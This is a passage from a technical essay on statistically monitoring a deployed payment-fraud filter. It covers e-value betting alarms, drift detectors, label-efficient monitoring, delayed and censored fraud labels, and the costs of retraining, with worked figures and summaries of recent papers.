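$$E_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i\,(z_i-0.25)\big)$$

where λᵢ is the size of the bet, which may depend on earlier frauds but not on the i-th. Suppose the engineers worry about a miss rate of 32%, the rate after fraudsters had adapted. The best fixed bet against that rate is about 0.373. Each miss then multiplies the evidence by 0.32/0.25 = 1.28, and each catch multiplies it by 0.68/0.75, or about 0.907. Ten frauds with three misses bring it from 1 to 1.06, which means almost nothing.

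The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 20. The chance that this ever happens to a filter within its tolerance is at most 5%:

1. If the chance of missing the next fraud is p, the average multiplier is 1.28p + 0.907(1 − p), or 0.907 + 0.373p. This is at most 1 whenever p is at most 25%.
2. The evidence starts at 1, so its average never rises above 1. That remains true if the firm freezes the evidence as soon as it reaches 20.
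3. Let q be the chance that the evidence has reached 20 by fraud number t. The average of the frozen evidence is then at least 20q.
4. So 20q ≤ 1, and q is at most 5%. This holds for every t, however long the firm keeps watching.

The firm can therefore check the evidence after every fraud. If the true miss rate is 32%, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

$$0.32\ln 1.28+0.68\ln 0.907\approx0.0124$$

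per fraud. It has to reach ln 20, about 3.0, which takes roughly 240 labelled frauds on average. At full coverage the firm sees that many in about nine days.

The first step of the proof requires the chance of a miss to stay at or below 25%, regardless of earlier results. Attacks of five similar payments break this condition because a filter that has just missed one payment will probably miss the next. The engineers can instead treat each attack as one case and let z be the share of its payments that the filter missed. The formula works for any z between 0 and 1, but the claim is then about the average attack.

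If the firm monitors each of its four regions as well as the total, with all five alarm thresholds set at 20, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 25%. Raising each threshold to 100 brings the limit back to 5%, but an alarm then takes about 370 frauds to trigger instead of 240.

### Changes that are small or come late

A bet designed to detect a miss rate of 32% can fail to detect a smaller excess. If the miss rate is 28%, the evidence tends to shrink slightly, so the filter could stay 3 points over its tolerance for years without an alarm. Even the best bet against 28% needs about 1,300 frauds to raise an alarm.

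Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, therefore let the bet depend on the data. If the average loss so far is μ̂, its variance is σ̂² and the tolerance is ε, they use

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\min\left\{\frac{\hat\mu-\varepsilon}{\hat\sigma^2+(\hat\mu-\varepsilon)^2},\;\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\right\}\right\}$$

The bet is zero while the average is within the tolerance and grows as the average rises above it. The proof still holds because each bet depends only on earlier cases.

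A long period of good performance makes a later failure harder to notice. Suppose the filter misses 20% of the first 1,000 frauds and 32% after that. With the fixed bet, the evidence falls so far during the good period that the alarm needs about 2,600 more frauds to go off. The adaptive bet doesn't lose evidence in the same way, but it can hardly begin until the average miss rate since release reaches 25%, which takes another 714 frauds. Timans and colleagues also prove a bound on the delay, and this bound grows with the time before the change. They shorten the delay by using only recent cases, but warn that a short window raises the chance of a false alarm.

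Another solution is to start a new bet every week, add up the money from all of them and sound the alarm when the total reaches c. If the filter is within its tolerance, each new bet adds at most 1 to the average total, so a false alarm comes after c weeks or more on average. With c at 260, that is at least five years. If the miss rate is 32%, a single new bet needs about 450 frauds to reach 260, however long the filter worked well beforehand. The guarantee is different, because a false alarm will come eventually, but this is probably the better choice for a filter that stays in use for years.

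Timans and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of data, with a tolerated error rate of 10% and a 10% limit on false alarms:

- A detector of unfamiliar images had learned from photographs of objects and gradually met more pictures of house numbers.
- A classifier of land use had learned from 11 years of satellite images and met the following five years.
- A model of a ship's gas turbine had learned from a healthy compressor and met one that was wearing out.

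Simply tracking the average error gave the fastest alarms but too many false ones. Among the methods with a guarantee, the betting method had the shortest delays on the satellite and turbine data, and in most realistic settings it was only a little slower than tracking the average error.

Two conditions limit what the firm can take from this. In the experiments, each label is available right after the decision, which no payments firm can expect. The guarantee also covers only one cut-off over time. If the firm monitors 50 cut-offs and keeps moving to one that hasn't raised an alarm, it is again making a selection that the guarantee doesn't cover.

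### Harmless and harmful shifts

Labels are slow, so many firms monitor the inputs instead. Solozobov describes the usual measure in finance, the population stability index. If category j had a share bⱼ of payments in the old data and aⱼ in the new, the index is

$$\sum_j (a_j-b_j)\ln\frac{a_j}{b_j}$$

and by custom a value above 0.2 counts as a significant shift. Suppose online payments rise from 50% to 75% of the total in December. The index is 0.27 and the alarm sounds, although the filter may be catching as many frauds as ever. Now suppose that one payment in 1,000 is a fraud, and that every fraudster moves from shops to the internet. The online share changes by at most 0.1 points and the index by about 0.000004. An index over all payments therefore reacts to shoppers and can hardly register the frauds.

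Solozobov tested input monitors on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial drift. A combination of the monitors detected every case in which the inputs changed, whether or not their relation to fraud also changed. The monitors detected none of the cases in which only that relation changed, because such a change can't be detected from the inputs alone.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, studied the opposite mistake, raising an alarm about a harmless change. They used TabPFN and TabICL, two pretrained networks that take a table of labelled cases as input and classify new rows without further training. Their monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on some familiar labelled cases. If the new batch resembles the familiar cases, these two goals conflict and the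 error on the familiar cases stays high. An unusually low error therefore means the new batch is different.

They compared CALD with 15 other label-free methods on 14 datasets, in batches of 128 cases. Seven of the shifts lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points and counted as harmful. The table averages the published results separately for those seven datasets and the other seven.

| What the monitor uses | Alarm when the shift is harmful | Silence when it is harmless |
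|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest familiar cases | 86% | 14% |
| Comparison of the two sets of inputs | 94% | 17% |
| The network's confidence | 95% | 45% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |

The two methods that measure only how far the inputs have moved detect most harmful shifts because they raise an alarm about almost everything. CALD does better, but it is only modestly better than monitoring the network's confidence. For these results, Nguyen and colleagues chose each dataset's learning rate using known shifted data, which a firm wouldn't have, though they report similar average detection with a fixed rate.

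They also prove that no monitor of this type can respond only to harmful shifts. The loss of accuracy depends only on how many cases move into the region where the model is wrong, while the monitor reacts to movement anywhere. An input alarm is therefore a good reason to send more payments to investigators, but not to withdraw a filter.

### A change in level or a change in ranking

Once labels arrive, the firm can work out what kind of repair it needs. If fraud has become twice as common at every risk score, the scores still rank payments correctly and the engineers only need to adjust the predicted probabilities. But if high scores no longer reliably indicate fraud, that adjustment won't be enough.

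Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates these for models that predict which American home loans the borrowers will repay early. If a model's predicted log-odds for a loan are θ, the true probability is

$$\sigma(\alpha+\beta\theta)$$

where σ is the logistic function. The level α moves when falling interest rates make everybody refinance, and β measures how strongly the scores relate to repayment. Given that 300 loans ended early in a month, the question of which 300 depends on β but not on α. Xu builds an e-value from that conditional probability, with the usual alarm at 20, and a separate monitor for the level.

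The data cover 1.3 million loans, and Xu held back the months from January 2016 to August 2025 until the analysis was finalized. The level monitor raised an alarm in January 2018. The monitor that tests whether β has fallen below a fixed limit never raised one. Another monitor, which looks for any change in β, signalled a decline in April 2018 for a model frozen since 2015.

Most of the ups and downs in the monthly ROC-AUC chart that many teams rely on may come from chance and from changes in the mix of loans, which is a reason to distrust the chart. When Xu simulated the study's months with β held constant, the simulation reproduced 70% of the month-to-month variance in the ROC-AUC of a regularly retrained model, though the 95% interval ran from 48% to 100%.

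### A few true labels and many guessed ones

Monitoring losses on labelled cases is reliable but slow when labels are scarce. A faster option is to monitor inputs, but this can easily mislead. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by using a second model to guess labels for many cases and a few true labels to correct the guesses.

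Suppose the second model guesses labels for 1,500 payments, and by those guesses the filter is wrong on 12%. Investigators check another 100 payments and find the filter wrong on 15%, but the second model's guesses for the same payments give 11%. The guesses are 4 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 4 = 16%. The estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are, because the correction measures their bias. Good guesses make it more precise, because the 100 checked payments are then needed only to estimate how often the guesses are wrong. If the guesses are poor, the method can give them less weight, based on earlier data.

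The monitor raises an alarm when a lower limit for the average error since release exceeds an upper limit for the error before release by more than a tolerance. The limits hold simultaneously at all times, so the firm can check as often as it likes. In the experiments, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each time step.

| Task | Error passes the limit | Combined method | True labels only | No labels |
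|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise, guesses from a larger network | 600 | 760 | 800 | no alarm |
| Images, guesses from the monitored network itself | not reported | 760 | 790 | not reported |
| Language model given harder questions | 280 | 500 | 530 | not reported |

The combined method shortened the delay by about a fifth in the first task and an eighth in the last. Better guesses shortened it more. When GPT-4.1 made the guesses, the alarm for the language model came at about step 450. In repeated trials without a harmful shift, the false alarm rate stayed below the target.

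The method reduces the number of labels needed, but by less than the ratio of 15 unlabelled cases to one labelled case might suggest. It also monitors the average since release, so it reacts slowly to a decline that follows a long good period. And it needs true labels from a random sample of cases, which a fraud filter prevents.

| What the firm monitors | Labels needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
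| Inputs or confidence | None | Alarms about harmless changes, misses new frauds that look like ordinary payments |
| Labelled losses | All cases or a random sample | Slow when labels are few |
| A few labels and many guesses | A small random sample | The gain depends on the quality of the guesses |

### Labels that arrive late

Late labels do not harm an e-value if the delay is unrelated to the outcome. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves a version of this for a firm that processes labels in the order they arrive and fixes the size of the bet before each batch.

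In fraud detection, the labeling delay depends heavily on the outcome. Investigators can confirm a blocked fraud within days, but they learn of a missed one only when the cardholder complains. Suppose the true miss rate is 32%, every caught fraud is labeled immediately, and half of the missed ones are still unreported after two weeks. The firm then sees 16 misses for every 68 catches, a miss rate of 19%, so the filter appears better than the incumbent.

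The safest remedy is to wait until each payment reaches the same age before counting it. Because the firm has a 60-day limit for fraud reports, it should add each payment to the evidence on day 60, even if it learns the label sooner. This delays the evidence by two months. Comparisons between merchants with and without the new filter need the same rule, because the filter can change how soon a label arrives.

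Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, avoid waiting for labels by counting each unlabelled case according to its predicted probabilities. A payment with a 30% fraud risk counts as 0.3 of a fraud until its label arrives. In some settings with real data, this corrected the estimated share of frauds caught, but it only partly corrected other measures such as F1. Errors in the probabilities carry over into the interim figure, and the probabilities are likely to be wrong just when fraudsters have changed their methods. The firm could use the interim figure as an early warning and wait for the matured labels before deciding whether to withdraw the component.

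Prati and de Faria also point out that a short window may contain no frauds at all. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent on average, a window of 1,000 payments contains no frauds about 37% of the time. The catch rate is then 0/0, which some software reports as 0 and some as 1, so the chart jumps even if performance hasn't changed. They recommend reporting no value for such windows.

### Payments that the filter blocks

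Waiting doesn't show whether blocked payments were frauds, since customers don't report them. Suppose the filter blocks 800 payments in a month and customers report 264 frauds that it missed. If all 800 were frauds, the miss rate is 264/1,064, or 24.8%, which is just within the tolerance, but nobody knows whether they all were.

The firm can fix this by letting a small random sample of flagged payments through. If it lets through 40 of the 800 flagged payments (5%) and 28 turn out to be frauds, then about 70% of all the flagged payments, or about 560, were frauds. The filter missed another 264, so its miss rate is 264/824, or 32%. With only 40 payments in the sample, the standard error of the miss rate is about 2.3 percentage points.

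If each of the 28 frauds costs 100 euros, the firm pays 2,800 euros a month for the information, or a little less if it counts the 12 honest customers it would otherwise have turned away. It can lower the cost by letting small payments through more often than large ones. As long as every flagged payment has a known, nonzero chance q of getting through, the firm can weight each one that does by 1/q, and its estimated total will still be right on average. If it always blocks flagged payments above 1,000 euros, it learns nothing about those.

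Fraudsters may exploit the exceptions. Someone who tries 20 times, with a 5% chance each time, has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The firm should therefore sample by card rather than by payment, so that trying again with the same card doesn't help.

A small sample also slows the alarm. With a 5% sample, each caught fraud with a known label stands for 20, and the firm has to place smaller bets to keep one such fraud from wiping out the evidence. The multiplier becomes

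$$1+\lambda\left(0.75\,u-\frac{0.25}{q}\,v\right)$$

where u is 1 for a missed fraud, v is 1 for a flagged fraud that the firm let through, and both are otherwise 0.

| Share of flagged payments let through | Frauds needed for an alarm | Frauds let through on purpose each month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 1,500 | 28 |
| 20% | about 500 | 113 |
| Every label known | about 240 | |

If investigators can tell whether a flagged payment is fraudulent by phoning the cardholder, the firm can check a random sample of flagged payments this way and still block the frauds. This takes staff time and relies on the investigators' verdicts.

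The sample is also useful for training. Tax and colleagues suggest using such a control group to set the cut-off, because the ordinary labels leave out whatever the filter blocked. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) makes a similar point about insurers, who usually investigate the most suspicious claims. A model trained on the results can learn the wrong pattern of fraud, because nobody checks the claims it rates as safe. The paper recommends choosing claims to investigate at random, with a probability proportional to the predicted risk.

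### What a slow alarm costs

Suppose the new filter misses 32% of frauds and the incumbent would have missed 20%. Let N be the number of labelled frauds needed for an alarm and r the number of frauds per month that the new filter handles. Let T₁ be the time until labels are final and T₂ the time it takes to switch back, both in months. The number of extra frauds missed is about

$$0.12\,\big(N+r\,(T_1+T_2)\big)$$

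With N at 242, labels after two months and three days to switch back, the result depends heavily on the stage:

| Share of merchants | Time until the switch back | Extra frauds missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.9 months | 40 |
| 50% | 2.7 months | 134 |
| 100% | 2.4 months | 239 |

It takes the same number of frauds to trigger the alarm at every stage. A small release saves money because fewer payments go through while the labels are maturing. It is also slow, and if the filter is good, the firm gives up eight months of lower running costs on 95% of its business. Few firms would wait that long, so the small-share stage mainly guards against disasters. A filter that missed 60% of frauds would trigger the alarm after about 28 frauds.

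Faster labels help more than a better test would. If investigators could settle every case immediately, the loss at full coverage would fall from 239 frauds to 39. If instead the firm relies on a 5% sample of flagged payments, N rises to about 1,500 and the loss grows by 150 frauds at every stage. The firm can multiply these figures by the chance that the filter fails and compare the results with the wages of a few more investigators.

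### A retrained filter is a new candidate

Retraining on the latest frauds after an alarm produces a different filter, so the evidence for the old one doesn't carry over. Engineers have usually tried several settings, and choosing among them brings back selection bias. The frauds that set off the alarm are now development data, so the new filter has to be tested on later ones.

Retraining may not fix the problem either. Xu's study compared a model retrained every January with one frozen from 2015. The level monitor was above its threshold in 69 of 116 months for the retrained model and in 70 for the frozen one. Nguyen and colleagues tried a version of TabPFN designed to cope with drift. It did measurably worse on three of their datasets, and every harmful shift remained harmful.

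A full test needs more than the 833 frauds that one month supplies, so it doesn't fit a monthly retraining schedule. With 833 frauds, a filter that truly catches 77% would have a lower limit of about 74.6% on average and would fail the 75% floor more often than it passed. The firm could retrain every quarter instead. Or it could compare each version with the previous one on the same frauds, which is much more precise when the versions are nearly identical. If the two versions disagree on 4% of frauds but catch the same number, a month of data can rule out a loss of more than about 1.1 percentage points. The firm would still need the comparison with a fixed reference.

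Monitoring should continue across versions. If the firm resets the evidence to 1 after each monthly retraining, it has twelve chances of a false alarm a year, with a combined probability of up to 46%, and it discards any evidence of a small excess that was building up. The 5% bound holds as long as the chance of missing the next fraud is at most 25%, whichever version is in use, so one continuous record can cover the whole service. The firm also tests each new version separately before it replaces the last.
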